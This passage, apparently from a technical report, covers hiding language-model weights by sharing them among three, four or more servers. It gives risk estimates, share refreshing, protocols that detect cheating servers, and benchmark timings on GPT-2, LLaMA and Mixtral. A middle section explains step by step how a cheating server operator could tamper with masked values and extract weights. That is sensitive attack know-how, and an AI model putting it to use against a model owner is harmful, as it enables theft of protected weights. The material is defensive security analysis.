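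The total rises to about 1.7% if there is also a 1% yearly chance of an event that compromises at least two servers at once, such as a flaw in their common software or the theft of the owner's deployment account. Engineers call such an event a common cause, and here it accounts for more than half of the total risk. Three servers are then only about three times safer than one server with a 5% risk. If the operators reduced each server's own risk to 1%, the independent part would fall to 0.03%, but the total would still be just over 1%.

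Nobody knows the probability that a single cause will compromise two servers, and an owner can easily underestimate it because the connection between them may not be visible until someone exploits it. An owner can reduce this risk by choosing operators in different countries, with different parent companies, that share no staff or login systems and don't rent machines from one another. Running different software on each server also helps, although three programs contain more flaws than one, so the chance that at least one server is compromised may rise.

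### Refreshing the shares

In cryptography, a mobile adversary is an attacker who takes over one server after another. *PROPYLA* (2017), a design for long-term secure data storage, counters such an attacker by having the servers regularly replace their shares with new ones unrelated to the old. The secret stays the same, and nobody has to reconstruct it.

The servers can change their shares without changing the weight by adding random numbers that sum to zero. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies this method to keys for digital signatures. Each party splits the number 0 into random shares, sends one to every other party, and adds the shares it receives to its own. The same method works for replicated shares of weights. Earlier, the owner split the weight 7 into 100, 50 and 113, mod 256. If the servers' random numbers for this weight are 20, 90 and 146,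 which add up to 0 mod 256, the new shares are 120, 140 and 3, which still add up to 7 mod 256.

An intruder who copied 100 and 50 from server 0 before the change, and 3 and 120 from server 2 after it, can't combine them to get the weight. Adding 100, 50 and 3 gives 153, which is unrelated to the weight. The intruder would also need to know how much the servers added to the second share, and every possible amount is equally likely.

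Refreshing the shares works only if the intruder can't predict the random numbers used, so the servers can't generate them from a seed he may already have stolen. *Pivot* (2026) describes a scheme that splits a secret key between servers. Every server contributes its own random numbers, and a single honest contribution makes the total unpredictable. The servers must also erase their old shares and everything they used to change them. If server 2 still had the numbers 20, 90 and 146, an intruder could subtract them from its new shares to recover the old ones, then combine those with what he took from server 0. Old backups are dangerous for the same reason. For a model with a trillion weights, each server holds 16 terabytes of shares and has to rewrite all of them at every refresh.

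In the illustrative figures, each server has a 14% chance of being breached over three years, and without refreshing, the chance that at least two are breached is 5.5%. Refreshing every year lowers the chance that at least two are breached in the same period to 2.2%, and refreshing every month lowers it to 0.2%, provided that each refresh also shuts the intruders out. The common cause adds about 3% over the same three years, which refreshing doesn't reduce because the attacker gets both servers' shares in the same period.

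Refreshing doesn't help if someone has already copied two servers' shares from the same period. It also relies on the operators to erase their old shares, which nobody outside can verify. If two operators secretly keep their shares from the same period, they can still combine them to recover the weights, even after both have stopped hosting the model.

### Separate institutions in practice

The closest precedent is World, a project that scans people's irises to check that nobody signs up twice. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which three parties hold shares of the iris data and compare new scans with them. Like three-server inference, it assumes that most of the parties are honest. Each party has eight H100 accelerators, and together the parties make 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Bloemen and colleagues expected the nodes to be in the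 same data centre because of the speed requirements. All three parties rent their machines from AWS, which puts AWS in a position to attack all of them.

World later brought in outside institutions to run the nodes. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names four operators: the engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean research university KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither of the two organisations behind the project runs a node. The security firm Least Authority had audited the software when it moved from two nodes to three (Least Authority, *World*, 2024). An audit can find programming errors but can't establish whether the institutions will keep their shares apart.

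World is good evidence that independent institutions in several countries can run such a system together. But its computation is much simpler than a language model's. Few organisations other than the large clouds could host a leading model, so a model owner would have fewer partners to choose from than World did.

Signal's system has reached millions of users and runs on three rival clouds, at a cost of $0.0025 per user per year. Signal itself deploys the software on all three, because Connell and colleagues judged that finding trustworthy partner organisations would be difficult and expensive. An attacker has to compromise all three clouds to get a user's key, but only two to rebuild weights from replicated shares. The higher threshold is practical for Signal because its servers store small secrets and don't need to communicate across clouds, while inference servers exchange messages throughout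 the computation. No one appears to have publicly deployed a commercial language model with its weights split between independent operators.

### Is an honest majority too much to assume?

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC*, call the usual threat models "overly idealistic" because real participants may collude and tamper with the computation. Some protocols stay secure when all parties but one are dishonest, but Wang and colleagues say these are an order of magnitude less efficient than honest-majority protocols. Their compromise is to add a helper trusted to follow the rules, because one trustworthy helper is easier to find than a trustworthy majority. The protocol then stays secure even if the other parties collude and cheat, as long as one of them remains honest.

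This changes the assumption but does not remove it. The system is secure against an attacker who corrupts all but one of the ordinary parties, or one who spies on the helper, but not if these two attackers share what they know. An owner would still have to find an institution that will not collude with the others, and judge its independence in the same way.

Defenders of three servers can also reply that a single host is already a single point of failure. Even with the common cause included, the illustrative risk was 1.7% for three servers and 5% for one. This is a good reply as long as the servers are separate. If the owner's deployment account reaches all three, or if they share a host, the owner has added the cryptography and still depends on one party. The comparison is also less favourable to three servers if the owner's single host is already very secure, since the common cause might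 then be the larger risk.

### A veto for each operator

Each operator also gains a veto over running the model. All three servers contribute to every multiplication, so if one stops sending messages, the computation stops. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) treats such a veto as a goal in its own right, and explores whether several parties could share a model so that each has to consent every time it runs or trains. MPC would allow this, with perfect secrecy as long as the parties do not collude, but the paper describes it as far too slow for training large networks.

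Their alternative gave each party some of the model's layers in plain form. They measured how much retraining a party would need to replace the layers it lacked, and found that this depended more on the type and position of the missing weights than on their number. Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, later divided the language model Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way. When two servers held the middle layers, each had about 3.3 billion of the 8 billion weights. Both methods give the parties a veto, but unlike with shares, each party can read and keep its own part of the model.

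Each operator in three-server inference has a limited veto. It can refuse to run the model after a certain date or beyond a certain number of requests, but it can't single out dangerous requests because it can't read the prompts. A dispute or bankruptcy at any one operator would also interrupt the service until the owner found a replacement. The veto doesn't stop an owner who keeps a plain copy of the weights and can run the model elsewhere. It also doesn't stop the other two operators if they collude, since they can rebuild the weights and run the model without the third.

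## Servers that cheat, and what a fourth server adds

An operator that can't find a partner to collude with can still try to get the weights by sending the other servers false numbers and studying the effect. Semi-honest protocols, such as the one by Dong and colleagues, don't guard against this.

### A false message as a probe

When the servers multiplied 7 by 5 in the earlier example, they sent each other the masked numbers 249, 130 and 168, which add up to 35 mod 256. Suppose server 2 sends 178 instead of 168 and uses 178 itself from then on. The three numbers now add up to 557, or 45 mod 256. Server 2 has raised the result by 10 without knowing the original value. The other servers can't detect the change, because only server 2 computed that number and 178 looks as random as 168.

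Server 2's operator learns nothing from this alone, since every number the server receives is still masked. The operator also needs to see how the model's answer changes, which only requires opening a customer account. Suppose the model's last layer is the small layer from the earlier example, with weights 7 and −2, inputs 5 and 3, and output 29. The operator sends a prompt as a client and receives 29, then sends the same prompt again while server 2 adds 1 to the first input. The result is now 36, and the difference of 7 is the first weight.

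A real last layer might have 4,096 inputs and produce a score for each of 100,000 tokens, which makes about 410 million weights. Shifting one input changes all 100,000 scores, so each tampered run reveals 100,000 weights. The operator would need one untampered run and 4,096 tampered ones to get the whole layer. If rounding errors obscure the differences, the operator can use larger shifts.

Tampering also helps the operator recover earlier layers, which are harder to reach because nonlinear functions lie between them and the answer. GELU turns a large negative number into almost zero and leaves a large positive number almost unchanged. The operator can add large shifts to switch off most of a layer and make the rest behave like plain multiplication, then work backwards from the layers it already knows. Nobody seems to have carried out the full attack on a language model split between three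 servers, so the number of queries a large model would take is unknown.

The owner would have trouble noticing the tampering. The server can limit it to requests from its own operator's account, which it can recognise because the operator's client program generated the shares. Other customers, and an owner who sends test prompts, still get correct answers.

### What cheating clients did to two-party protocols

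*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated an attack of this kind on semi-honest protocols between a client and a server that owns the model. A client that departed from the protocol could learn the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the model's answers, and the attack worked on much deeper networks. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, who later proposed a more efficient defence, say the attack extracts the server's whole model.

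In a two-party protocol, the client is one of the two computers that compute the activations, so it can falsify them. It also receives the answer. Anyone running modified client software therefore has what the attack requires. Lehmkuhl and colleagues stress that clients are numerous, have varying motives and can behave as they like.

With three outside servers, the client only sends shares of its prompt and receives shares of the answer. A cheating customer who controls no server can't alter the activations. The customer can send two servers different copies of the same share, but the servers can compare their copies before they start. The attack requires both a customer account and control of a server, which narrows the suspects from every customer to the three operators and anyone who has broken into their machines. The owner split the weights to stop these same attackers, and they can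 easily get a customer account.

A protocol with malicious security has to withstand a corrupt server that works with the client. *Tetrad* (Koti, Patra and colleagues, 2022), for example, guarantees security against one such server. In the two-party setting, Lehmkuhl and colleagues built a protocol that resists cheating clients, and its online phase was only 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of the equivalent semi-honest protocol. However, it assumes that the server follows the rules.

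### How three servers catch a cheat

With replicated sharing, the servers can check for cheating whenever they reveal a number. Each server lacks one of the three shares, and the other two both hold it. They can both send it, or one can send the share and the other a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the share. The recipient compares the two messages and stops the computation if they don't match, so a single cheating server can't get a false share accepted.

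This doesn't catch the false 178, because server 2 made that number and no other server had a copy to compare it with. *Fantastic Four* (Dalskov, Escudero and Keller, 2021) points out this gap and closes it by having the servers do each calculation twice, once on the real value and once on the value multiplied by a secret random number r.

Suppose r is 11. The servers compute shares of 11 × 35 = 385, or 129 mod 256, alongside shares of 35. If server 2 raises the 35 to 45, the second value should become 11 × 45 = 495, or 239 mod 256, but it is still 129. To hide its change, server 2 would have to add 110 to the second value, but it can't work out that number because the servers hold r only in shares. Before they release a result, the servers test whether r times the first value equals the second, without revealing either value.

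In arithmetic mod 256, an error of 128 would go unnoticed whenever r is even, because 128 times an even number is 0. Dalskov and colleagues therefore add 40 bits to every number, which cuts the chance that a change goes undetected to about one in a trillion. The three servers then send 624 bits in total per multiplication, compared with 192 in the semi-honest version. The servers can test many values in one batch by multiplying each by a random number and adding the results.

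The servers have to finish the test before the client receives the scores, because if they discover an error afterwards, the operator has already learned what it wanted. A language model sends scores for every new token, so the servers have to finish a test before each token's scores are sent, not just at the end of the answer. They also need to keep r secret when they test. An earlier protocol revealed r at the end, after which nothing computed with it could be trusted. Dalskov and colleagues kept r secret by adding one more secret multiplication, so an owner can share a model's weights once and the servers can test each later answer separately.

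Under security with abort, the servers stop without giving an answer when they detect cheating, and the cheating server learns nothing about the weights. But any one operator can still halt the service, and the others may not be able to prove which server forced the stop.

### What the protection costs on GPT-2

Cheng, Xia and colleagues describe *Mosformer* (2025) as the first three-server system with malicious security that efficiently runs language models such as GPT-2 without changing or retraining them. It withstands one server that cheats in any way.

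Most of the design effort went into the nonlinear functions, where checking had added the most overhead. The servers look up these functions in public tables without learning which entry they read. One server makes a list with a 1 at a secret position and zeros everywhere else. It gives each of the other two servers a short key, which they expand into random-looking lists that add up to the original. These two servers then reveal only the distance between the hidden input and the secret position. They shift their lists by that distance and multiply them by the table, which gives them shares of the correct entry.

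A full table for a 32-bit input would have more than 4 billion entries. For functions such as division, Cheng and colleagues first scale the input into a narrow range, which keeps the table below 4,096 entries. They also use shorter numbers where they can, with only 16 bits for GELU compared with 64 for matrix multiplication.

A cheating server could prepare a bad list, so the two servers that receive the keys check that it contains a single 1 in the right place. Each of the three possible pairs of servers computes every comparison, such as whether a number is negative. If only one server cheats, one pair is honest, and a test with a secret multiplier exposes any error the cheating server introduced in the other two pairs' calculations.

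Cheng and colleagues measured the overhead of these checks by running the same system without them, in semi-honest form. The figures below are for the smallest version of GPT-2 with a 64-token prompt, on a 5-gigabit-per-second local network.

| | Semi-honest | Malicious | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online time | 5.70 s | 17.38 s | 3.0 times |
| Online traffic | 0.45 GB | 3.07 GB | 6.8 times |
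| Offline time | 33.01 s | 54.75 s | 1.7 times |
| Offline traffic | 20.18 GB | 33.67 GB | 1.7 times |

A client waits three times as long, or about four times as long on a slower local network of 1 gigabit a second, where the online time rises from 9.70 to 39.26 seconds. A service that handles one prompt after another must also repeat the offline work for each, because the keys can't be reused. With both phases counted, the total on the faster network rises from 39 to 72 seconds, slightly less than double. Sending 33.67 GB at 5 gigabits a second takes 54 seconds, which is nearly all the offline time, so a faster network would help a great deal.

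This comparison may slightly understate the traffic the checks add, because Cheng and colleagues' baseline is a stripped-down version of a system they designed for malicious security. A system built for semi-honest servers can use less traffic. Dong and colleagues' system needs 7.82 GB for the same task, compared with 36.74 GB for the checked version across both phases.

The loss of accuracy is small. GPT-2's perplexity, for which lower is better, rose from 37.5 to 38.4, mostly because of the shorter numbers. But Cheng and colleagues conclude that running modern large language models under cryptographic protection is still impractical. In their tests, computation with protection against a cheating server took two to four times as long as the semi-honest version, which is already slow.

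### A fourth server makes checking cheap

The checks in a three-server system take a lot of work because only one server computes each share of a product. With four servers, at least two can compute each part of the product. Dalskov and colleagues split each value into four shares and give each server all but one of them. The weight 7 might become 100, 50, 20 and 93, which add up to 263, or 7 mod 256. One server lacks the 100, another lacks the 50, and so on. As before, a single server learns nothing about the weight.

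A product of two such values has sixteen terms, each made from one share of each value. For every term, at least two of the four servers hold both shares and can compute it. One of them sends the result, masked, to a server that needs it, and the other sends a hash. If the first server changes the number, the hash doesn't match and the recipient raises the alarm. This check would catch the change from 168 to 178 without a secret multiplier or a second calculation. The servers can combine the hashes for a long series of messages into one, so the check adds almost no traffic.

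The four servers together send six numbers per multiplication, or 384 bits with 64-bit numbers. That is twice the traffic of three semi-honest servers but well below the 624 bits that Dalskov and colleagues' three-server protocol needs to detect cheating. As with three servers, the traffic for a sum of products doesn't depend on the number of products.

Dalskov and colleagues compared the protocols by training small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For a three-layer network, one pass through the training data took 33.8 seconds with three semi-honest servers, 51.1 seconds with four servers that checked for cheating, and 573.7 seconds with three servers that checked. Across the networks they tried, checking with four servers took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the semi-honest version, and checking with three took 8 to 17 times as long. Cheng and colleagues later measured a much smaller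 three-server slowdown on GPT-2, a factor of three, but the two teams used different protocols and tasks. It is therefore uncertain how much time a fourth server would save on a language model.

Koti and colleagues reduce the work further by giving the servers different roles. Before the prompt arrives, the servers prepare a random mask for each value. Once it arrives, two servers do most of the computing on masked values, a third helps check the results, and the fourth has little to do. For each multiplication, the servers send five numbers instead of six, two of them in advance. Because cloud companies charge for the time a machine is running, keeping two of the four servers mostly idle also saves money. Koti and colleagues tested image classifiers too, and report inference up to five times faster than an earlier four-server system.

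With a fourth server, the owner pays for more storage. Each server holds three shares of every weight instead of two, so a model with a trillion weights takes up 24 terabytes per server instead of 16, and 96 terabytes in total instead of 48.

### Finishing the job when a server fails

Some four-server protocols can finish a computation even if one server cheats or breaks down, a property called robustness. In a three-server system, any one operator can block the computation, and robustness would prevent this. But the usual way to achieve it is dangerous for an owner who wants to hide model weights.

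When a number and its hash don't match, either one of the two senders cheated or the recipient is lying about what it received. The fourth server took no part in the exchange, so it must be honest if only one server is corrupt. The others can send it all their shares and let it finish the computation on the plain values. The robust version of Koti and colleagues' protocol works this way, using an honest server as a trusted party. In a system meant to hide a model, this gives the weights to one operator.

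The formal definition of security permits this because it restricts only what the corrupt server learns. But the model owner wanted to keep the weights from all four operators, including those whose servers follow the rules. An honest operator could receive the whole model because of a fault in another operator's server. Dalskov and colleagues object to the method for this reason, and add that an honest provider may not want to be responsible for storing other people's secrets.

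Their own solution keeps everything in shares. The servers narrow the suspects to two and exclude one, even though it may be innocent. The remaining three convert their four-way shares into three-way shares without sending any messages. For the weight 7, if they exclude the server that lacks the 100, they can merge the 100 and the 93 into 193. The new shares, 193, 50 and 20, still add up to 263. The three servers then continue with the three-server protocol and its stricter checks. If another error occurs, the remaining suspect must be guilty, so they exclude it too. The last two servers finish the computation, and the wrongly excluded server can return to supply them with random numbers.

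A cheating server could send its own shares to an honest one, which could then rebuild the model. Dalskov and colleagues assume that honest servers don't keep messages that aren't part of the protocol, but an operator tempted by the weights might well keep them. They implemented only the versions that abort, so the overhead of continuing after a failure has not been tested in practice. An owner who cares more about secrecy than uninterrupted service should choose a protocol that stops when something goes wrong.

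### Six pairs instead of three

A fourth server does not make collusion harder. In the systems of Dalskov and colleagues and of Koti and colleagues, any two servers together hold all four shares, so two operators can still rebuild the weights. The fourth server also raises the number of pairs from three to six, and any pair might be bribed, agree secretly to collude or share a weakness.

The earlier illustrative figures show the effect. With the same 5% yearly risk for each server, the chance that at least two of four fall in the same year is

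6 × 0.05² × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ = 0.0140

or 1.4%, twice the 0.7% for three servers. Adding the 1% chance of a common cause brings the total to about 2.4%, compared with 1.7%. The owner must also find a fourth operator that is independent of the other three.

Four servers can catch an operator that cheats alone with little slowdown, but any of six pairs of operators could collude. Three servers with malicious security run more slowly, but they also protect against an operator that cheats alone, and only three pairs could collude. If hiding the weights is the whole purpose, the three-server version looks like the better choice wherever the owner can accept the slower speed. The fourth server makes more sense if the operators are very unlikely to collude and the service needs the extra speed to be usable.

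### More than four servers

To make collusion harder, the owner needs a scheme in which two servers' shares are not enough to reconstruct the weights. Honest-majority protocols need at least five servers to tolerate two corrupt ones. With the same illustrative figures, the chance that three or more of five servers are compromised in one year is about 0.12%, a sixth of the figure for three servers. A common cause that compromises three of the five would still expose the weights.

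Replicated sharing requires each server to hold more shares as the number of servers grows, so larger systems generally use Shamir sharing instead. Shamir sharing hides a value as a point on a curve and gives each server a different point on that curve. With five servers and a suitable curve, any three of the servers' points determine the value, while any two reveal nothing about it.

Few researchers have built such systems for neural networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, note that most of these protocols support at most four parties. They hide several values on one curve, which cut total traffic by up to 6.8 times compared with a 2024 system. Hiding more values on each curve lowers the number of corrupt servers the method can withstand. With 21 servers, that number falls from ten to six when each curve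 holds five values instead of one. Their protocols are also semi-honest, and they tested them on image networks. Li, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings*, pack values only for the nonlinear functions and use ordinary Shamir sharing for matrix multiplication. They report 3.6 to 6.1 times less traffic than the same 2024 system.

*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines many servers with malicious security and is aimed at large language models. In earlier systems of this kind, the traffic for nonlinear functions grew with the square of the number of servers. In *SMASH* it grows in proportion to that number, so tripling the servers triples the traffic instead of multiplying it by nine. The number of online rounds also stays constant, which makes the system less sensitive to long distances between servers and would help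 an owner who wants operators in different countries.

Lv and colleagues report that their system runs up to 18.9 times faster than existing frameworks such as MP-SPDZ, a general-purpose toolkit for multiparty computation. Those frameworks are slow, so the result doesn't show that a many-server system can compete with three servers on speed. Extra servers also add protection for the weights only if they raise the number of operators who must collude. Even then, the owner would have to find five or more independent companies that can each host a share of a large model, and finding three is already difficult.

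## Measured speed and traffic on language models

The three servers can multiply a prompt by hidden weights with little traffic. Most of the communication happens in the nonlinear functions between the matrix products. These are softmax, GELU or the similar SiLU, and normalisation, which rescales each token's values to a standard size. These functions need comparisons, divisions or exponentials, which the servers must build from many small multiplications.

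### Why a comparison is expensive

Suppose the servers must determine whether a hidden number is negative. In arithmetic mod 256, the numbers from 128 to 255 represent negative numbers, as 254 represented −2 earlier. The signs of the shares don't determine the sign of the hidden number. For example, 35 is positive, but its shares were 249, 130 and 168, which all represent negative numbers. The sign is the highest binary digit of the shares' sum mod 256, and that digit depends on the carries from all the lower digits.

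The servers therefore turn the number into shares of its binary digits and add digit by digit, as an electronic adder does, without seeing any of the digits. According to Cheng and colleagues, this usually takes three AND operations per digit, or 192 for a 64-bit number. An AND multiplies two hidden bits, and in the semi-honest version each server sends one bit for it. Each server therefore sends 24 bytes per comparison, against 8 bytes for the matrix product that produced the number. The comparison also takes several rounds, because the carries must pass from the lowest digit to the highest.

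Division takes even longer. Falcon, an older three-server system that can detect cheating, takes 171 rounds to compute the reciprocal of a hidden number. Cheng and colleagues reduced this to 42 rounds with their lookup tables.

### GELU step by step

GELU's usual formula contains a hyperbolic tangent, which would take the servers a long series of operations. PUMA, the system by Dong and colleagues, uses simpler formulas for four ranges:

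| Range of x | Formula |
|---|---|
| Below −4 | 0 |
| −4 to −1.95 | F₀(x) = −0.0110x³ − 0.1181x² − 0.4223x − 0.5054 |
| −1.95 to 3 | F₁(x) = 0.0018x⁶ − 0.0377x⁴ + 0.3603x² + 0.5x + 0.0085 |
| Above 3 | x |

The result is never wrong by more than about 0.014, and the average error is below 0.002. The servers compute it as follows:

1. They make three secret comparisons: is x below −4, is it below −1.95, and is it above 3? Each answer is a hidden bit, b₀, b₁ or b₂.
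2. They combine the bits into three hidden selectors, one for each range except the lowest. The selector for F₀ is b₀ ⊕ b₁, the one for F₁ is b₁ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ 1, and the one for x is b₂. The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", which the servers can compute on shared bits without messages.
3. They compute x², x³, x⁴ and x⁶ with four secret multiplications.
4. They evaluate both polynomials. The coefficients are public, so each server multiplies its own shares by them, and the servers then shorten the results.
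5. They multiply F₀(x), F₁(x) and x by their selectors and add the three products.

For x = 1, all three comparisons give 0, so the selectors are 0, 1 and 0. The polynomials give F₀(1) = −1.057 and F₁(1) = 0.833. The sum is 0 × (−1.057) + 1 × 0.833 + 0 × 1 = 0.833, and the true value is 0.841.

The smallest GPT-2 applies GELU to 3,072 values per token in each of its 12 layers. A 64-token prompt therefore needs about 2.4 million GELUs and 7 million comparisons, which require roughly 170 megabytes of traffic per server. The servers process all the values in a layer together, so the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of values.

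### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax takes a row of scores, subtracts the largest from each, raises e to the power of each result, and divides each of these powers by their total. To find the largest of 64 hidden scores, the servers compare them in pairs and keep the larger of each pair until one remains. This takes 63 comparisons in six stages, and each stage has to wait for the one before.

For the exponential, Dong and colleagues use the formula (1 + x/32)³², which takes only five squarings. For x = −1 it gives 0.362, where the exact value is 0.368. They set the result to zero for x below −14, where it would be lost to rounding anyway. To avoid most of the divisions, the servers compute the reciprocal of each row's total once and multiply every entry in the row by it. Normalisation similarly uses one reciprocal square root per token.

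Softmax takes more time and traffic as prompts get longer, because the table of attention scores grows with the square of the length. In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026) timed CrypTen, an older program for secure computation, on the model Llama2-7B with a 512-token prompt. Softmax took 200 of the 429 seconds, SiLU took 87 and normalisation took 28. The three functions accounted for 73% of the time and 79% of the 702 gigabytes of traffic. On GPT-2, whose matrices are much smaller, they took 92% of the time.

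### LLaMA-7B on three servers

Dong and colleagues describe PUMA as the first system to run a model as large as LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, under multiparty computation. They used three machines, each with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, and a message's round trip between machines took 0.1 milliseconds. PUMA's security is semi-honest, meaning it assumes that each machine follows the protocol but may try to learn secrets from the data it receives.

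| Prompt | New tokens | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 1 | 122 s | 0.907 GB |
| 8 tokens | 1 | 200 s | 1.794 GB |
| 8 tokens | 2 | 365 s | 3.857 GB |

Most of the time must have gone into work inside the machines rather than communication between them. Even a 5-gigabit-per-second connection could carry 1.794 gigabytes in three seconds, and 200 seconds would be enough for two million round trips at 0.1 milliseconds each. Faster chips and better software could therefore help a great deal.

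The smallest GPT-2 needed 1.875 gigabytes of traffic for a 16-token prompt, or 0.12 gigabytes per token, while LLaMA-7B needed 0.22 gigabytes per token. LLaMA-7B has more than 50 times as many weights but needed only about twice as much traffic per token. The rule for matrix products predicts this, since traffic grows with the width of the layers and not with the number of weights.

The second new token took another 164 seconds and 2.06 gigabytes of traffic. That is slightly more traffic than the whole 8-token prompt needed, so the servers apparently processed the entire text again. Ordinary services avoid this by storing the intermediate values of earlier tokens. Three servers could store these values as shares, which might reduce the traffic for each further token to about an eighth of the prompt's. Without such storage, a 100-token answer would take at least four and a half hours at the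 measured speed.

In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Dong and colleagues still report just under five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B. They compare this with more than 13 minutes for the same prompt on BumbleBee, a system in which the client and the model's owner compute the answer together without a third party.

### Shorter numbers and prepared tables

Two later three-server systems reduced the time and traffic needed for the nonlinear functions. Ditto, from 2024, runs parts of the model on shorter numbers and retrains the model to cope with the coarser rounding. Mosformer, by Cheng and colleagues, uses the lookup tables and shorter numbers described earlier. In a test on a basic transformer, shortening the numbers cut time by about 30% and traffic by about 25%.

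Cheng and colleagues compared all three on the smallest GPT-2 with a 64-token prompt. The local network carried 5 gigabits a second with a delay of 0.4 milliseconds. The wide-area network, which simulated servers far apart, carried 400 megabits a second with a delay of 40 milliseconds. Every figure is for semi-honest security.

| | Local network | Wide-area network | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 38.33 s | 357.65 s | 7.82 GB |
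| Ditto | 29.41 s | 233.32 s | 5.18 GB |
| Mosformer, online | 5.70 s | 65.45 s | 0.45 GB |
| Mosformer, offline | 33.01 s | 419.06 s | 20.18 GB |

If Mosformer's offline phase is finished before a prompt arrives, the client gets the next token in a fifth of the time Ditto takes. With the offline phase included, Mosformer takes 39 seconds on the local network and eight minutes on the wide-area one, longer than Ditto in both cases. A service that is busy only in the daytime could run the offline phase at night, if it had room to store 20 gigabytes for every token it expected to produce for prompts of this length. A service under constant load would gain nothing because it would have no idle time in which to prepare.

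The comparison is also imprecise, because Cheng and colleagues ran only their own system and copied the other figures from earlier papers, which don't report how many processor threads the tests used. Dong and colleagues had measured 24.86 seconds for PUMA with the same model and prompt length, on a network with a longer delay. By that figure, Mosformer's online phase is about four times faster than PUMA instead of nearly seven. Protection against a server that cheats would roughly triple the online time, as described earlier.

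PUMA and Mosformer both ran on CPUs. Dong and colleagues expected that using numbers with fewer bits, together with hardware acceleration, could cut inference on large models to seconds. Three-party computation can run on GPUs, as it does in World's iris-matching system. For language models, detailed GPU measurements are available from two-server systems.

### Two servers and a dealer

The two-server system SIGMA uses function secret sharing. Before the prompt arrives, a dealer picks a random mask r for every value x the model will compute, and prepares a key for each server that encodes the function to be applied, adjusted for the mask. During the computation, the servers reveal x + r to each other, from which they learn nothing about x. Each server then applies its key to x + r on its own, and the two results are shares of the answer. The servers exchange far fewer messages this way than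 if they built the function out of multiplications. Mosformer's tables use the same idea, but its three servers prepare the keys for one another.

Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, replaced SIGMA's separately designed protocols for each function with a single scheme. For every value, one batch of comparisons finds the range it falls in, and one table lookup fetches the right coefficients. They ran both systems on two recent Nvidia graphics cards, one for each server:

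| Model | Prompt | SIGMA, online | FuseFSS, online | FuseFSS, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 128 tokens | 1.4 s | 1.1 s | 12 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 16 tokens | 6.1 s | 5.6 s | 69 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 tokens | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 tokens | 12.5 s | 10.6 s | 160 GB |

These times are well below PUMA's 200 seconds for a shorter prompt, though the hardware is newer and the online times exclude generating and delivering the keys. For LLaMA-7B, the dealer took 5.1 seconds to generate 134 gigabytes of keys, which would take more than three and a half minutes to deliver over a 5-gigabit-per-second connection. The servers can use each key only once, so every further token needs a new set.

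The improvement over SIGMA is modest because the new scheme speeds up only part of the work. Within softmax, the exponentials and divisions became about 4.5 times faster, and finding the largest score then took about half of the remaining time. On the small model BERT-base, the nonlinear functions fell from 56% of the running time to 42%.

Ma and colleagues treat the model's weights as public unless they state otherwise, so their published times may understate how long inference would take with secret weights. They say their method also works with layers whose weights are held in shares, in which case neither server would see them.

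The dealer also has to be trustworthy. It knows every mask, so a dealer that colluded with one server could unmask everything that server had seen. An owner who uses two servers and hires an outside dealer still has three pairs of parties that must not collude, as with three servers.

The owner could act as the dealer. It already knows the weights, so only the two servers would have to be kept from colluding, which reduces the number of risky pairs from three to one. But the owner would then need a trusted machine with a fast GPU that would work for five seconds on each token. Zhao and Fang note that Llama2-7B takes less than a second to process a 64-token prompt without protection. An owner with such a machine could run the model on it directly, without the two servers.

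### Mixtral, the largest model in these tests

Zhao and Fang's own system, SOAL, also uses two parties and a dealer. It exploits the fact that most of a language model's activations lie in a narrow range, while a few tokens, such as full stops and line breaks, produce values far outside it. In Llama2-7B, the inputs to normalisation run from about 0.00001 to 1,000. The protocol has to cover this whole span, which takes more digits or more repetitions.

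The extreme values occur where such a token first appears. SOAL therefore puts a few of these tokens in front of every prompt and computes their activations once, in advance. The values for the actual prompt then stay within a small range, which simpler formulas can handle.

Softmax gets a further shortcut because it subtracts the largest score only to keep the numbers from growing too big, and any number close to the largest would do. Zhao and Fang found that the largest score is in one of a few predictable positions more than 90% of the time. The parties compare only those positions, so the work no longer grows with prompt length. Zhao and Fang report that softmax became more than five times faster, and SiLU and normalisation about twice as fast.

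The tests used two Nvidia A100 chips and 512-token prompts. For Llama2-7B, the time to generate one new token fell from 429 to 194 seconds. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 47 billion weights, took 668 seconds. It is by far the largest model in the tests described here.

| System | Parties | Model | Prompt | Time for one token | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three servers | LLaMA-7B | 8 tokens | 200 s | 1.8 GB sent |
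| FuseFSS | Two servers and a dealer | LLaMA-7B | 64 tokens | 8.9 s online | 134 GB of keys |
| SOAL | Two parties and a dealer | Llama2-7B | 512 tokens | 194 s | 261 GB sent |
| SOAL | Two parties and a dealer | Mixtral 8x7B | 512 tokens | 668 s | 985 GB sent |

In SOAL, the system behind the Mixtral result, the two parties are the user and the company that owns the model, so it hides the weights from the user but not from a cloud operator that hosts the company's side. To hide them from operators, the owner would have to give shares of the weights to two independent hosts instead.

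The traffic suggests that this would take about the same resources. About 760 of the 985 gigabytes are unrelated to the nonlinear functions, or about 16 bytes for each of Mixtral's weights. Two parties that hold the weights as shares would send about this much if they exchanged a masked copy of every weight, as they do in the usual two-party multiplication. Three servers with replicated shares avoid this traffic, which is a considerable advantage for a large model.

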